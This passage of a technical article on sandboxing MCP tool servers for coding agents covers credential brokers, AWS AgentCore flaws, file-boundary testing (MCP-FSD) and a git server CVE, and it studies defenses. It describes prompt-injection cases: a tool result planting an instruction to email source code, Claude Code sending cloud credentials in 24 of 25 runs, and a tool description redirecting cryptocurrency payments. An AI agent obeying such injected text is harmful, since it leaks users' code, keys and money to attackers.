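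One of Kenney and colleagues' connections, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the URL. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that each service needs its own setup. They also rate the risk from overly broad permissions at 15 out of 25 with the broker and 20 without it. These scores are their own judgments, but the small difference makes sense because hiding a token doesn't reduce what it permits.

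| | Token in the environment | Short-lived, narrow token | Broker with request rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server holds | a token for all of Ana's repositories | a token for `shop`, valid for an hour | a placeholder |
| What an attacker can steal | access until Ana revokes the token | access to `shop` until the token expires | no usable token |
| Misuse during the session | anything the token permits | bad commits to `shop`, or leaks through it | any request the rules allow, including bad commits to `shop` |
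| Misuse after the session | possible from any machine that can reach the host | possible until the token expires | none with this token |

A broker and a narrow token work well together because the code host still limits the token to `shop` if the broker's rules contain a mistake.

### Cloud credentials inside the sandbox

Two AgentCore flaws could let attackers reach cloud credentials without escaping the microVM. To install packages in the Code Interpreter's sandbox, a function in AgentCore's Python SDK built a shell command from package names without checking them thoroughly enough. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a crafted name could run commands in the sandbox, where researchers then read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's role.

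An application exposed its credentials only if all of these were true:

- An attacker could influence the package names passed to the function.
- The application used a vulnerable SDK version.
- Its Code Interpreter was a custom one with a role attached.

AWS fixed the first flaw in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust found a way past the new check. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced a second fix, in version 1.18.1, on July 23, and BeyondTrust published its technical account on September 28. AWS advises against passing untrusted or model-written package names to the function.

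How much damage an attacker could do depended on the role. BeyondTrust had already warned that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read all of a customer's S3 storage and every secret in AWS's secret store. Unit 42 also reported problems with the default roles, and says AWS then added a warning that they are meant for development and testing. Code that doesn't use AWS services needs no role, and without one, these flaws would have exposed no role credentials.

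Since February 14, 2026, AWS has also required newly deployed agents to obtain a session token before requesting these credentials from the service inside the microVM. This helps against an attacker who can only trick an agent into fetching a web address, but not against one who can run code in the sandbox, because that code can obtain the token too.

### Why false results reach the model

The client still has to read the server's results, however strong the isolation is. An isolation mechanism can limit the size of a message, but it can't verify that a file contains what the server reports.

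A false result from one server may lead the agent to misuse another. Suppose Ana also has a mail server that can contact her mail provider. The repository server returns the file that the agent requested, with an added paragraph telling the agent to email the project's source code to a "reviewer". If the model follows the instruction, the mail server sends the code using its own token and approved host, and neither sandbox blocks this because both are working as configured.

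Security researchers call the agent in this situation a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who shouldn't have that authority. If Ana rarely needs to send mail while coding, disconnecting the mail server may protect her project better than tightening the repository server's sandbox.

A benign server can cause the same problem by returning text that an attacker planted, as in the GitHub case from early 2025. Anthropic points out that checking the tool's code for malware doesn't reveal such text.

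Models resist many such instructions, but not all. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

In a separate internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Limits on file and network access could have stopped the leak.

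### Checking results and reviewing files

The client, or a proxy between it and the server, can check a tool result before the model reads it. If a tool should return the number of changed files, the client can reject anything that isn't a number. For longer text, a small model can look for suspicious instructions. Claude Code and Cowork route tool calls through proxies that can inspect results this way. Anthropic prefers live checks because a successful attack may appear in the log only as an ordinary, authorized call.

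None of these checks reliably catches a false result that looks plausible. If the server reports that a commit changed nothing, Ana needs to check that against a source the server doesn't control, such as git running outside the server's sandbox.

An application can also split reading and acting between two agents. The first reads the untrusted results but has no tools for sending or changing anything. It passes fixed fields, such as file names and line counts, to a second agent that has those tools but never sees the original text. Instructions can still get through in a field that allows free text. Anthropic warns that the arrangement can make attacks easier if the second agent trusts the first one's output more than an ordinary tool result. It also doesn't suit tasks where the second agent needs the original text, such as editing a README.

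Asking the user to approve each action is an imperfect safeguard. Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for serious actions such as deletion, publication outside the organization and permission changes.

Trusted programs on the host may later run files that a server writes in a shared folder. To reduce this risk, the launcher can give the server a copy of the project and hold the server's changes for review, as Sandlock can. The developer should review the changes as plain text before opening the copy in her editor or running its tests. Checking only the build scripts would be quicker but less safe, because the tests also run ordinary source files. Running the tests in their own sandbox, without a token or network access, gives her some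 protection against changes she misses.

### The six attempts

Egress control and a broker don't change the outcome of attempts 1 and 4 for a server in the hardened container. The table covers the attempts that depend on network access, credentials, results or files, and assumes the attacker controls the server's code.

| Attempt | Host list, token in the environment | Request rules and a broker | The same, with result checks and file review |
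|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | partly open in the project folder | partly open in the project folder | stopped if Ana notices the change |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | direct connection stopped, but the token can leak through the approved host or a tool result | stopped, while pushes to `shop` work | stopped, while pushes to `shop` work |
| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds | harder |

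The proxy also gives an attacker another target for attempt 5, because it runs outside the sandbox and processes data from the server. Anthropic says the virtual machines and system-call filters in its products have been dependable, but the proxy it built itself failed.

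## Writing a server's permissions and testing them

Each sandbox described so far enforces a policy, a written list of what one server may read, write, contact and consume. For the repository server, the list looks like this:

```
read      /usr, /opt/repo, /etc/ssl
write     /home/ana/shop, except .git/hooks and .git/config
contact   git.example.com, port 443, paths under /ana/shop.git/
run       programs in /usr, including git
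receive   a placeholder for REPO_TOKEN
consume   512 MiB of memory, half a processor, 64 processes and threads
```

This policy was easy to write because the example began by stating what the server needs. Most packages come with no such statement, so Ana has to work it out. She notices a missing permission when a tool breaks, but she probably never finds out about an unnecessary one, because everything still works.

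### What each source of evidence misses

| Source | What it shows about the repository server | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Launch configuration | the project folder and the token's name | hosts, libraries, the need for git |
| Tool schemas and descriptions | which arguments are paths, and that one tool pushes | which folders and hosts are legitimate, hidden side effects |
| Source code | calls to git, file functions, written-out host names | work inside libraries, values set at run time |
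| Traces of normal use | files opened, hosts contacted, programs started | anything that didn't happen during the recording |

The launch configuration is the best evidence of what Ana intends, if she wrote it herself. People often copy it from a server's setup instructions, which may specify broader permissions than the server needs. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, compared the instructions of 254 public database servers with their code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified broader database permissions than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted rows.

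MAP caps each server process at read-only, write or administrative access. It checks every SQL statement as it leaves the process, so it works even if several servers share one database account. MAP added 28 µs to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. It requires the server and the database to run on the same machine, and someone still has to choose each process's cap. If Ana can create a separate, limited database account for each server, that is simpler.

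Developers write tool descriptions for the language model, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) used a language model to compare the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. The model reported mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), across 35% of the servers. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. A manual check of 400 results found errors in 8 of 200 reported mismatches and 5 of 200 reported matches. Because the model reported far more matches than mismatches, the true share of mismatches is probably a little higher than 9.93%.

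The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that promised functions the code didn't have. A policy based on such a description grants access the server never needs. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. A policy based on those descriptions would break the tool or, if it was loose, allow the side effect unnoticed.

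Source code is more reliable, but it shows what a server does, which may differ from what it should do. If Ana generates a policy from a malicious package, the attacker's host may end up on the approved list. Source analyzers can also miss problems. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The source analyzer detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't parse their code properly. Running the servers in a sandbox detected all nine. Nine servers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an analyzer that can't parse a language may report nothing, which a user can easily mistake for a clean result.

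### Learning a policy from normal use

To record what a server does, Ana can run it in a sandbox under `strace`, a Linux tool that logs system calls:

```
strace -f -e trace=openat,connect,execve -o trace.txt \
  /opt/repo/bin/repo-server /home/ana/shop
```

The log includes network addresses but not the paths of web requests. A logging proxy can record those paths. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) put such a proxy around ten real MCP servers.

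A policy made from this log permits everything the server did during the recording. If the server sent usage statistics to its maintainer, the policy allows connections to the maintainer's host, and if malicious code was already contacting an attacker's host, the policy allows that too. The policy can also block legitimate actions that Ana rarely takes. For example, Git may run a different program when it resolves a conflict or cleans up old data, and the policy would block that program if it didn't run during the recording.

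Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, measured both kinds of error for rules on an agent's tool calls. They recorded 60 normal runs of each of two applications, grouped similar inputs, and turned each group into a text pattern with limits on size and time. They also recorded the order in which the agent used its tools. The method assumes nothing bad happens during recording and allows rare inputs to be dropped.

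In tests by Abaev and colleagues, the rules wrongly refused 8 of 80 normal runs and missed 2 of 20 violations. Four of the wrongly refused runs had unusually long inputs or running times, and the other four departed from the recorded workflows. The researchers separately counted six other normal runs that failed because the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools.

Patterns built from ten recorded runs accepted any text, while those built from 60 were much narrower. Someone still has to read the patterns. Abaev and colleagues describe one as limiting an agent to `.txt` files in two folders, but as printed, its last alternative accepts any `.txt` path without spaces, including paths that leave those folders through `..`. Their checks also run inside the agent, so they can't stop a compromised server from making its own system calls.

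*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports a similar problem with permissions derived from reference runs, which could block legitimate variation in a tool's arguments. Permissions for individual calls also failed to catch sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination.

People who write permission rules by hand seem to make them too broad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote four rules for an agent in advance and others approved its actions one at a time. In the initial sample, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. That group had only 16 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 40 points).

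The model can't reliably make up for a loose policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, carefully crafted attacks got four models, including GPT-5, to misuse their tools in 84.8% of cases. Anthropic reported far lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a different benchmark, so the figure depends heavily on the model and the attack.

### Generated permissions in AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) has MCP servers declare the permissions they need, as Android apps do. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or making outgoing connections. At launch, the user specifies the particular folder or host, and a Docker container enforces these permissions.

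One language model reads the server's code and documentation and writes five draft manifests, which a second model merges into one. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 of the most popular servers, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's. This cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

The servers' maintainers received 96 manifests. Seventeen maintainers accepted theirs, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and 71 didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 maintainers who accepted or rejected a manifest. Maintainers who found a manifest wrong may have been less inclined to reply.

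Bühler and colleagues also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 96.5% of all entries, but that figure counts every capability that both versions left out, such as camera access for a database server. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generator had omitted, errors that would break a feature without exposing anything.

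All these figures cover only the general capabilities. Whether attempt 1 succeeds depends on whether the user then enters `/home/ana/shop` or `/home/ana`, and the study didn't measure how well users make that choice.

The sandbox added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to startup, depending on the server and the machine. Once a server was running, the sandbox added an average of less than a millisecond to each file or network operation.

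In a security test, a malicious server tried to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted, it couldn't read the key either. The sandbox also stopped an altered Google Maps server that assembled the attacker's address from character codes. The manifest for that test was generated from the original version of the server. If the generator had read the altered code, it might have allowed the attacker's address or failed to detect it.

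AgentBound didn't stop attacks that stayed within the server's permissions. In one, a time server's tool description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so a malicious installation script could use the network without those restrictions.

Some agents include a command that lets users sandbox a server themselves. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has `codex sandbox`, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an MCP server among its examples.

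### How MCP-FSD defines and tests a file boundary

Even an accurate manifest doesn't reveal whether an attacker can steer a tool beyond its proper files. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) describes MCP-FSD, a system that looks for such tools and tests whether a sandbox contains them. Huang and colleagues call the flaw filesystem capability laundering. A tool *t* in a deployment *d* has it if:

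```
Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)
```

`Reach(t)` is the set of file reads and writes that an attacker can cause by steering the tool's arguments. `B(t; d)` is the set justified by the tool's name, description and schema, together with how the user deployed it. The tool is flawed if `Reach(t)` contains anything outside `B(t; d)`. Reading Ana's notes folder is justified for a general file server she launched for her whole home directory, but not for a tool she launched for one repository.

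Nobody has written down `B` for most tools, so MCP-FSD estimates it:

1. It takes the working directory, any root folders and any paths in environment variables from the launch configuration.
2. It finds the arguments in the schema that hold paths.
3. It collects the paths that appear in the tool's code, and whether the code reads or writes them.
4. A language model drafts a policy from the launch configuration, the schema and the description.
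5. If the code uses paths that the draft doesn't cover, MCP-FSD adds them.
6. It divides the result into read-write and read-only paths.

The fifth step keeps a server from failing because it can't load a library. It also turns existing behavior into permissions, as traces do, so a sensitive path written into the code could end up in the policy. Huang and colleagues say inferred policies need review before anyone enforces them.

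MCP-FSD then puts a fake credential outside the estimated boundary and a harmless file inside it, and makes three runs:

| Run | Call | Sandbox | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | off | the reply contains the fake credential |
| 2 | normal | on | the call works and the sandbox denies nothing |
| 3 | the same attack | on | the reply doesn't contain the credential |

Run 1 removes warnings about flaws that no one can exploit. Run 2 rejects a policy that protects the files only by breaking the tool. Run 3 also accepts an empty reply, which doesn't show exactly what the sandbox blocked.

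### From 21,097 listings to 150 cases

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers they classified | 4,806 |
| Classified servers with file access outside their category | 787 (16.4%) |
| Servers with source-analysis results | 4,292 |
| Servers flagged by that analysis | 2,818 |
| Cases that passed all three runs | 150 |

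The 787 servers aren't necessarily flawed. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory has to save its notes somewhere, even though its category isn't file handling. Huang and colleagues treat the count as a rough first signal and had no independent labels to check it against.

The study did check two later classifiers, each against about 300 hand-labeled examples. The classifier for tools that reach beyond their stated purpose produced one false alarm and missed six cases. The classifier for path checks an attacker could bypass, such as the Filesystem server's old prefix check, produced seven false alarms and missed one case. These results measure how well a language model read the code. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the estimated boundaries, which matters more because a boundary that is too narrow turns proper access into a violation, and one that is too wide hides a real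 flaw.

About 86% of the Python servers started, compared with 24% of the Go servers and 12% of the Rust servers. As a result, 97% of the remaining servers used Python or Node. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The percentages describe popular kinds of local server that are easy to run, and may not hold for other servers.

Huang and colleagues selected the 150 cases for passing all three runs, so the cases don't measure how often sandboxing succeeds. They excluded any case in which the sandbox failed to stop the attack or broke the normal call, and they don't report how many candidates failed. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that process isolation "reliably enforces" these limits without disrupting normal use. The cases do show that these particular flaws were real and that a narrow file policy stopped the tested attacks.

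All the sandboxed runs used nono on macOS, so they don't test the Linux mechanisms on Ana's laptop. The study didn't cover malicious server code or sandbox escapes, so attempt 5 remains untested. It also focused on reading. In a separate example, a tool in the server mcp-architect could write outside its storage folder, but the researchers didn't search for such writes systematically.

They also did not search for harmful combinations of tools, where one tool writes a file and another later reads it. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a system that looks for these chains by mapping how tools depend on one another. A finding counts as confirmed only after a person has reproduced the effect in an isolated sandbox.

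Huang and colleagues report 13 security advisories, including two numbered vulnerabilities (CVEs) in the MCP project's git server. In their detailed account, they describe all 13 as reports submitted to maintainers and still awaiting fixes or CVE numbers, but both git flaws already had fixes.

### The git server's staging flaw

The MCP project's reference git server does much the same job as Ana's repository server. Its `git_add` tool stages files, meaning it copies their contents into git's storage for the next commit. Another tool shows the staged changes.

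`git_add` passed the agent's list of files to GitPython, a Python library, and neither checked that each file was inside the repository. An attacker who could influence that list could get a private key staged, and the next request for staged changes would return the key to the agent. If the agent committed and pushed the changes, the key would also reach the code-hosting service.

The flaw exposed files outside the repository that the server's account could read. Version 2026.1.14 fixed it by passing the list of files to the git program itself, which rejects any outside the repository. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the flaw, lists a severity of 6.4 out of 10.

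In MCP-FSD's estimate, the tool could write to the repository and read its own libraries. The three runs, on the version before the fix, went as follows:

1. Without a sandbox, staging a file outside the repository and asking for the changes returned the fake credential.
2. With the sandbox, staging a normal project file worked.
3. With the sandbox, the attack failed with a "permission denied" error.

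The source code alone didn't show all the file access, because GitPython did the reading. A trace of normal use would have listed only project files and libraries, and a policy based on it would have stopped the attack. The file tree in Ana's bubblewrap sandbox doesn't contain the key, so even the old version couldn't stage it. She should still update, because the flaw could expose files in any other folder attached to the sandbox.

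The second flaw, CVE-2025-68143, let the server's `git_init` tool create a repository in any folder the server could write to, including one that held keys. Later calls stayed inside that new repository, so they would have passed a check that rejected paths outside it. The project fixed this by removing the tool. A policy should take its boundary from the launch configuration, because an attacker may be able to choose a boundary passed as an argument.

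Huang and colleagues suggest adding a field to the protocol in which each tool declares the files it needs. A client could show the declaration to the user before approval and then enforce it. That would help with honest servers, but a sandbox around the whole process would still have to allow everything any of the server's tools needs. Enforcing separate limits for each tool would require running each in its own process.

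### Eight tests for the repository server

Ana can test her own policy in the same way. She creates `/home/ana/marker.txt` with a made-up secret in it, so that a failed test exposes nothing real. Then she copies her launch script, replaces the server's command at the end with `bash`, and runs these commands inside the sandbox:

| Resource | Permitted action | Forbidden action | How the forbidden action should fail |
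|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `touch /home/ana/shop/test.tmp` | `cat /home/ana/marker.txt` | the file doesn't exist |
| Network | `git ls-remote https://git.example.com/ana/shop.git` | `curl https://example.org` | the proxy refuses the connection |
| Processes | `git status` | start 100 copies of `sleep 60` at once | the kernel refuses to start more |
| Memory | `python3 -c 'x = b"x" * (300 << 20)'` | the same with `600` in place of `300` | the kernel kills the whole group |

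The memory commands fill 300 MiB and 600 MiB, below and above the 512 MiB limit. The 600 MiB command has to come last because it also ends the shell. Ana's first `curl` tests the proxy's list. She should then run it again with `--noproxy '*'`, which tests the empty network namespace by attempting a direct connection.

She should first run the forbidden actions outside the sandbox, where they should all succeed. Otherwise a mistyped path or a website that is down could look like a working limit. She should use `bash` in place of the server because the server's own path check might refuse to read the marker file, and the request would never reach the sandbox. She also needs to call each of the server's real tools once, since the four permitted commands don't cover everything the server does.

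Like the ten checks that Wang and Zheng ran on Sandlock, these tests catch mistakes in the configuration, not escapes.

Ana should repeat all eight tests after every change to the policy and every update to the server, git, the sandbox program or the kernel. A server update is most likely to break a permitted action, while a sandbox update could allow a forbidden one without anyone noticing.

Ana should also record the server's connections again after each update and compare them with the previous list. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes an MCP server whose developers do this as part of their security checks. They log every `connect` call in a session and permit only the local machine, name lookups and GitHub's release service. If a new version of the repository server tries to contact another host, Ana should find out why before she adds that host to the policy.
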